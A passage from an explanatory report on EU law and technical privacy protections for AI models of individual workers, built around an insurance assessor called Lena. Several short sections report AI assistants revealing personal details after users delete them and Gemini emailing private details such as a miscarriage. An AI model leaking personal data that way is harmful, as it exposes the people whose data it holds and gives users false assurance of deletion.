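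Delivery riders have even stronger protection. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who get their work through apps, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. It forbids platforms to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to use personal data to predict whether the worker will join a union. These bans apply even if no one trusts or acts on the prediction. Euronews (2025) reports that European rules on algorithmic management, meaning software that directs or assesses workers, are largely limited to platform work. Lena, who works for an insurer, therefore doesn't have this protection.

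Bonagiri and colleagues overstate the gap in the law. Legislators have chosen to regulate some claims about people's minds, and general data protection law applies to any claim about a person's mind once a system stores it. The gap may be even smaller for Diego, because software intended to guide treatment usually counts as a medical device in the EU and needs clinical evidence.

Their claim is partly right, however. Outside medicine, an organisation rarely has to show that a statement about someone's mind is true before its staff rely on it. The AI Act will require accuracy suited to a system's intended purpose, but a developer can describe that purpose as "supporting claims training" and never test the inferences that managers read. A company might also say that it is modelling "assessors like Lena", so that no individual has rights over the result, and then apply the result to her. The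 GDPR should then apply, because the prediction relates to her, but she would have to find out about it first. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, so a friend who built a private imitation of someone from old messages could fall outside it.

### Would it be enough to enforce the existing rules?

There is a good case that Europe needs inspectors more than new laws. In 2020 Hamburg's regulator fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. The company combined these notes with work records to build profiles, which it used to make decisions about the employees. In 2024 France's regulator fined a property company €40,000 for software that measured staff inactivity and took regular screenshots of their computers. Neither regulator needed a law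 about cognitive digital twins. Two years of Lena's screenshots might well fail the same rules on proportionality, regardless of what she signed.

Such cases can be hard to discover. H&M's files came to light because a configuration error made them visible across the company for a few hours. A list of inferences on a vendor's server might never surface that way. *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a study of ten EU countries by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, found that workplace data rights are widely underenforced and that national practice differs sharply. The right of access is a partial exception. In the first Italian case in which a court recognised a platform worker as an employee, the worker had used an access request to get evidence. Those who think enforcement would be enough should therefore worry about the proposal to restrict access requests.

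Others doubt that better enforcement could make up for how these laws were designed. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* argues that the GDPR and the AI Act take a consumer's point of view and were never designed for workers. Lena would have to leave her job to avoid the kind of monitoring that a consumer can avoid by leaving a website. EU lawmakers have called for specific rules on algorithmic management, which would include human oversight and a right to an explanation and a review, according to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*. Some national laws already give workers collective power. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor how staff behave or perform.

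New rules could also block useful tools. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary from the law and economics outlet Truth on the Market, argues that regulators already read "personal data" far too broadly. It calls for the EU to adopt the Commission's original legal ground for developing AI and an exception for sensitive data that appears in training material by accident. Without such changes, a developer could have to comply with Article 9 because of a stray mention of someone's illness in millions of documents.

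The concern that the law could reach too far is strongest where a person wants to be modelled. Erler and Müller discuss proposals for an AI adviser that would monitor a person's body, mental state and surroundings, and warn them when tiredness might be affecting a moral judgement. They also describe brain-computer interfaces that let paralysed people control a wheelchair or a speech synthesiser. A law that treated every inference about a mental state as forbidden or highly sensitive would make such tools harder to build, and would arguably cover a spelling checker that guesses what the writer meant.

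Bonagiri and colleagues' proposal is vulnerable to this objection. They would treat a cognitive digital twin as high-risk in healthcare, education and employment, among other fields, and high-risk systems would have to meet all ten of their requirements, including independent review of institutional simulations in proportion to the risk. A clinic with two psychiatrists might give up. Bonagiri and colleagues also want "evidentiary humility", meaning that developers should state what a system models, from which data and with how much uncertainty. That would be much less of a burden, and a tool that works should be able to meet that requirement.

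A narrow rule could apply only when an institution relies on a statement about somebody else's mind, leaving people free to model themselves. The institution would need evidence for the kind of statement it relies on. Lena's company could use its test on 200 hard claims to support a prediction of how she would decide a claim, but its only evidence that she "is unsure about water damage" would be a recording of four minutes in which she did not type.

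## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

A rule about evidence would help Lena only after the system had recorded those four minutes, turned them into a statement and shown it to a manager. Other protections apply earlier, by keeping the recording away from other people, limiting what it contains, or controlling who may question the model. Most of them reduce accuracy, and several protect her colleagues or the company's vendor better than they protect her.

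### Keeping the data on the person's own hardware

Local processing keeps recording, storage and modelling on a device the person controls, so no company receives the raw traces. This protects well against leaks and reuse by a vendor. WorkComposer could not have left 21 million screenshots in open cloud storage if each one had stayed on an employee's machine.

LongNAP's memory of a person's traces can stay on the device, but Shaikh and colleagues sent the screenshots to Google's Gemini models for captioning. They used a service their university had approved for health data and trained their own models on machines they managed. They acknowledge that an individual user would find such precautions very challenging.

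The LongNAP paper describes two ways to keep more of the system private, both of which reduce accuracy. The user's device could build the whole model, which limits the model's size. Or the developer could avoid tuning the reasoning stage on any particular person, so that personal information stays in local memory and out of the weights. LongNAP's results suggest that the second option would reduce accuracy considerably, since models trained on a person's own records predicted that person much better than one trained on other people's.

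Shaikh and colleagues expect local models to get cheaper. They suggest that, until then, a small local model could remove private details before anything leaves the device, or a relay could stop the provider from connecting one request with the next. The relay would probably protect people less than it seems to, because Pham and colleagues could often link anonymous chats to an account by their style and subject.

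None of this helps Lena while her employer owns the computer, because running the model locally hides her notes from the vendor but not from her manager. She would be much better protected if the model ran on a machine she controlled and she released each answer herself. But the company would then lose the model when she resigned, and it wanted the model partly to keep her knowledge after she left. It could also hardly let her take two years of claimants' calls home.

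### Collecting and keeping less

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more than the purpose needs. The phone app from Kim, Robinson and colleagues does this by storing a step count and a few other scores instead of the recordings. This prevents anyone from later searching the recordings for something else, but also from using them to correct a bad score or apply a better method. The scores can also be sensitive. A step count that falls sharply for three weeks might reveal Lena's depression as clearly as her notes do.

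Separate switches for each kind of data let a person turn off the most intrusive kinds. Keystrokes are a good candidate, because hardly anyone controls what the pauses in their typing reveal. But they are also useful. Two members of Shaikh and colleagues' team compared screen captions in pairs. Captions written with the record of keystrokes and clicks won 86% of their comparisons, while captions written without it won 50%. The test used only half an hour of one person's recordings, and better captions don't necessarily mean better predictions of claims decisions.

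Lena's employer could measure how much each kind of data improves the model. For example, it could rebuild the model without keystrokes and test it again on the 200 claims it held back. If the model matched 167 of her decisions instead of 168, the company would have no good reason to record keystrokes. Leaving out the claimants' side of her calls would be a harder choice, because it would protect hundreds of bystanders but remove the only evidence that a claimant's story sounded rehearsed.

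Automatic expiry deletes data after a fixed time. This might improve Lena's model by removing her early, lenient decisions on water damage. But it would also delete records of rare events, such as the harbour flood, which the company may want to consult ten years later. Expiry also has to cover whatever the system derived from the data. Shaikh and colleagues released a version of LongNAP that trains on each action once and then discards it, but its memory of conclusions about the user never resets. If such conclusions have entered the model's weights, the company has to rely on machine unlearning, which is unreliable.

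Keeping less can improve an assistant's memory when space is limited. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) simulated 20 users over 15 to 20 months. Each had long projects that an assistant should remember, such as planning a honeymoon, and passing questions that it could forget. The system kept substantially more of the useful information when the researchers told it which sessions mattered, but the gains were small when software had to work this out. So a company can't yet rely on software to decide what is safe to forget, and a person has to set at least some of the rules.

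### Hiding one person in a crowd

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random noise so that a result reveals little about whether any one person's data went into it. The definition compares two datasets that are identical except that one includes Lena's data. For every possible result:

P(result with Lena's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without Lena's data)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. The number e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values require more noise. Practical versions add a tiny allowance, called delta, for rare results that exceed the limit.

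If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Lena took part in a survey on burnout, the definition limits how much seeing the published result can raise that estimate.

| Epsilon | Most that Lena's data can multiply the probability of any result | Highest a 50% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Real attackers usually learn much less than the limit allows, so a large epsilon can still give some protection even though it guarantees almost none.

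Adding noise to a count makes it less accurate, which matters more in small groups. One person can change a count by at most one, so the standard method adds noise that averages 1/ε in size. At an epsilon of 0.1, the published number of burnt-out assessors would be wrong by about ten people on average. That error would make the count useless for a team of 40 but would be negligible for a company of 40,000.

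Training a model this way means capping how far any single example can move the weights, then adding noise to the combined change. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a small language model that Google trained from scratch with an epsilon of at most 2. The researchers gave it the beginnings of roughly a million passages from its training data and did not detect it reproducing the rest of any of them, whereas all the earlier Gemma models they tested had memorised some text. But it answered only 11% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for a similar model trained without the noise. Google says it is about as useful as ordinary models from around five years earlier.

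The guarantee also applies to each stretch of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than to each person. Someone whose writing fills ten stretches has a combined epsilon of up to 20, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

Adding noise can also make a model's claims less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older open model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics too recent for it to know, then had it write articles on those topics. When the model was trained without noise, 37.7% of its claims were correct. At an epsilon of 16, 33.8% were correct, a drop that could be due to chance. At 8, 31.6% were correct, slightly below the 32.9% that the model scored before it had seen the articles. The models made false statements about what they had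 failed to learn instead of leaving it out. Models trained with noise learned a fact only if it recurred several times.

Noise can also protect the search that fetches records from a memory. In one *ScoreShield* (2026) setup, accuracy fell from 55% without noise to 39% at an epsilon of 1, below the 46% baseline. It recovered to 52–55% only at an epsilon of 100.

### Why noise cannot hide Lena from a model of Lena

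Differential privacy guarantees that results would be nearly the same without Lena's data, but the company wants a model whose answers depend on her data. With strong protection, a model of Lena is little more than a model of her colleagues. For example, suppose Lena would certainly refuse a claim that a model trained only on her colleagues' decisions would refuse 20% of the time. If the company adds her data with an epsilon of 1, the new model can refuse that claim at most 54% of the time (0.20 × 2.718). For the model to refuse 40 such claims 96% of the time each, the company would need an epsilon of more than 60, assuming that the answers are independent.

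Noise could still hide single notes in her model. If the definition of privacy compared her archive with and without one note, the model might lose the price of the hormone injections but keep her habit of asking for photographs, which appears in hundreds of notes. But the method needs a large dataset. Ramesh and colleagues added 20,000 articles for this reason, and two years of daily notes come to fewer than 500.

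Lena's colleagues can benefit more. Joint differential privacy hides each person's data from everyone else but lets their own model use it without noise. *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a "billboard" design for this, in which a server publishes noisy findings about the whole group and each person combines them with their own records to make a personal model. *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023) extends the idea to organisations that each hold many people's data. With the billboard design, all 40 assessors could have models that learned from the others without exposing any one of them, although 40 is again a small group.

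Personal records can stay on each person's computer. In federated learning, every computer trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a server averages. This avoids creating one large archive that someone could leak. But the changes can reveal the data. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues reconstructed images and text from them in 2019, so developers usually need to add encryption or noise. Averaging also doesn't protect the person when a model is trained on only one person's data.

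Secure hardware uses a special area of a processor that keeps data encrypted while working on it, so the company that runs the server should not be able to read the data. The owner can check which program is running before sending anything. In 2025 researchers defeated such protections on Intel and AMD chips with a device that cost about $50, though they needed physical access to the machine. Even perfect hardware would only keep the vendor out, so a manager with permission to question Lena's model would get the same answers as before.

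Salha-Galvan and Xu warn against confusing three claims: that a model is differentially private, that it did not memorise someone's data, and that the whole system protects that person's privacy. A company could truthfully make the first claim about its language model and then connect the model to an unprotected memory full of Lena's notes.

### Seeing, correcting and deleting what a system remembers

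Most assistants with a memory let users inspect and delete its entries. Users have to do this after the entries are saved because they rarely choose what goes in. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory and found that only 4% followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found much the same in the records of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also found that the memory tended to record passing mentions of symptoms as lasting diagnoses. Both studies searched for words such as "remember", so they may have missed subtler requests, but not enough to change the finding that most entries were saved without one.

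The list that users see is also incomplete. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika conversations in which two invented users mentioned personal details in passing. ChatGPT's memory page showed about 40% of the 83 kinds of detail, but the assistant revealed about 71% when asked about each one. Across the five products, direct questions revealed 21 percentage points more than the visible memory. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still disclosed something in at least one test. ChatGPT gave the right detail, including a bowel disease, in 27% of its answers to direct questions. Claude did so in 0.6% and Gemini in none, although Gemini disclosed a few details under other kinds of questioning.

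The exact percentages come from two invented users and could easily change, and the companies may have altered their products since. But a control that shows and deletes only part of the memory gives people false confidence, which may lead them to disclose more.

Many users don't know which controls exist. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) asked ten computing students how they could protect sensitive information in ChatGPT. All ten said they could leave it out, and none mentioned switching off the memory. The students then used a panel that highlighted names and addresses, offered to mask them, and had a button for the memory setting. At least a week later, all ten mentioned masking details, but only two mentioned the memory. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards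 LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) similarly found in interviews that people protect themselves mainly by choosing what to disclose. Lena can choose what to put in a note, but she can't make that choice while software records her screen all day.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *What should AI forget?* that the usual controls offer no easy option to someone who realises halfway through a conversation that it has become private. Users can switch off memory entirely, delete items one by one, or start a temporary chat, which they have to choose before they say anything. The researchers identified 15 kinds of information that users wanted an assistant to forget, based on 179 incidents reported by 146 people. Some, such as moments of emotional vulnerability, are missing from the usual legal lists.

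They then built a filter called FENCE. Users choose the categories once, and the software keeps any conversation that falls into them out of the memory, though the assistant can still use the information during that conversation. Fifteen people compared FENCE with deleting entries afterwards, and described it as easier to use and more trustworthy. Their preference doesn't show how often the filter misses something. But a standing rule would suit Lena better, because she would make one decision instead of hundreds. She could bar notes about her health from the archive in month 0, before she became ill and had less energy to manage settings.

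### Keeping a remembered fact in its place

Deletion doesn't suit a person who wants the system to remember a fact but use it only where appropriate. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2026) tested language models on profiles of invented people, each with more than 100 personal attributes, using tasks for which some attributes were necessary and others inappropriate. Leading models revealed up to 69% of attributes in the wrong setting. Prompts that stressed privacy did not solve the problem, because the models then tended to share everything or nothing.

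Limiting what the system may look up seems to work better than instructing it to be discreet. *HEAMS* (2026) tested ways of giving a model memory on 729 tasks. Without memory, the model leaked 1% of the details it should have withheld, but was helpful only 34% of the time. With memory, it was helpful 75% to 95% of the time and leaked 35% to 53% of those details. For one memory system, a rule that allowed it to recall only what the task needed cut leaks from 35% to 17% and helpfulness from 75% to 70%. The share of answers that were helpful and leaked nothing rose from 31% to 46%. That improvement justifies the small loss of helpfulness, though more than half the answers were still unhelpful or leaked something.

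Later changes to a model can undo this restraint. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start to volunteer private details, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. An insurer that keeps tuning its assistant would have to repeat its privacy tests after each change.

The consequences are worse when the system can act, because the recipient of an email still has it after the user deletes the memory. Jarin and colleagues let Gemini send emails for invented users. In 32% of the cases they tested, the emails contained personal details that the current conversation had not supplied, including a home address, a miscarriage and heavy drinking.

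### Rules for whoever holds the model

Technical controls do little to protect Lena from whoever holds the model. Institutions that hold it have to set binding limits on themselves, or someone else has to impose them.

In 2024 Park and colleagues proposed two levels of access to their bank of simulated Americans. Researchers could generally get combined answers to fixed questions, but would need approval to put open questions to individual agents. This is sensible, but combined answers can still expose people. If 23 of 40 simulated assessors would refuse a claim, and 22 of the remaining 39 would refuse it when Lena's model is left out, then her model refuses it. To prevent this, the operator has to add noise to the totals or block questions about groups that differ by one person.

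Logs and review are meant to catch uses that nobody approved. Layered consent records what Lena permitted, and Bonagiri and colleagues want the data to carry tags that enforce those permissions, with contracts that bind anyone who receives it. They also want the system to log, for each answer, the data and model version used, the instructions, the uncertainty, any human approval and whether the institution relied on the result. From this log, a reviewer could find the manager who asked about a travel-heavy portfolio, a secondment and part-time work in one week. Salha-Galvan and Xu would have auditors check such histories of use, along with what the system fetched internally, and weigh the exposure against the benefit.

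The reviewer should not report to the person who wants the new use, and has to inspect the running system as well as the paperwork. Meta had a privacy review for its keystroke programme and still left employee data accessible to the whole company. Logs also create a privacy risk. A list of every question about Lena's health would be sensitive, so it needs restricted access and an expiry date.

Labels are comparatively easy to add. Bonagiri and colleagues want a twin's messages to be labelled as the twin's, including those it only helped write. A claimant who knows software wrote his refusal can ask to deal with Lena herself. The label doesn't show whether the refusal was right, and "approved by Lena" would mislead him if she had approved 60 letters that hour.

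The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty, which would go further by requiring companies to act in the best interests of people whose data they hold, roughly as a lawyer must for a client. It would bar Lena's employer from using the model to find the lowest pay rise she would accept, even if her consent form seemed to allow it. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised a related proposal in 2019, partly because company directors already owe loyalty to the business and its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. The conflict is sharper for an employer, which bargains with Lena every year. It might be easier to enforce a short list of forbidden uses, or to have an outside trustee hold the model and answer only questions about claims.

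Collective bargaining has produced some of the most concrete rules so far. After a 118-day strike in 2023, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a contract that requires film studios to give an actor a reasonably specific description of the intended use and get the actor's consent before they create or use a digital replica. The contract also sets rules for payment. Insurance assessors could ask for the same terms, and for a share of the savings if the model keeps working after they leave. However, few of them have the bargaining power of film actors, and a strike that long is expensive.

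### Matching protections to risks

| Protection | Risk it reduces | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Local processing | Leaks and reuse by a vendor | Lower accuracy, and little help if the employer owns the device |
| Derived features, switches and expiry | Later searches of old recordings | Nobody can recheck the originals, and inferences may outlast them |
| Differential privacy | Exposure of one person among many | Lower accuracy, and no use for hiding the subject of a personal model |
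| Federated learning | Theft of one central archive | Changes to the weights can reveal data |
| Secure hardware | Snooping by whoever runs the server | Physical attacks, and questions from authorised users |
| Memory controls | Unwanted or wrong entries | Hidden entries, incomplete deletion and effort for the user |
| Recall limited to the task | Facts that reach the wrong setting | Slightly less helpful answers, and many remaining leaks |
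| Access tiers | Misuse of simulated people | Someone can subtract one total from another |
| Independent review and audit logs | New uses that nobody approved | Staff time, and a sensitive log |
| Labels | Mistaking the model for the person | No effect on accuracy |
| Duty of loyalty | Use of the model against the person | Conflicts with the holder's own interests |
| Collective bargaining | Pressure to agree | Needs bargaining power, and a majority may outvote the individual |

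The protections in the table leave some risks unaddressed. Safeguards inside a product can't stop an outsider from building a shadow twin, as Bonagiri and colleagues point out, and none of these protections limits what can be inferred about Lena from other people's records. An access rule or an encryption key also wouldn't correct a model that is wrong about her reasons, or stop her from writing and deciding differently because she knows she is being recorded.
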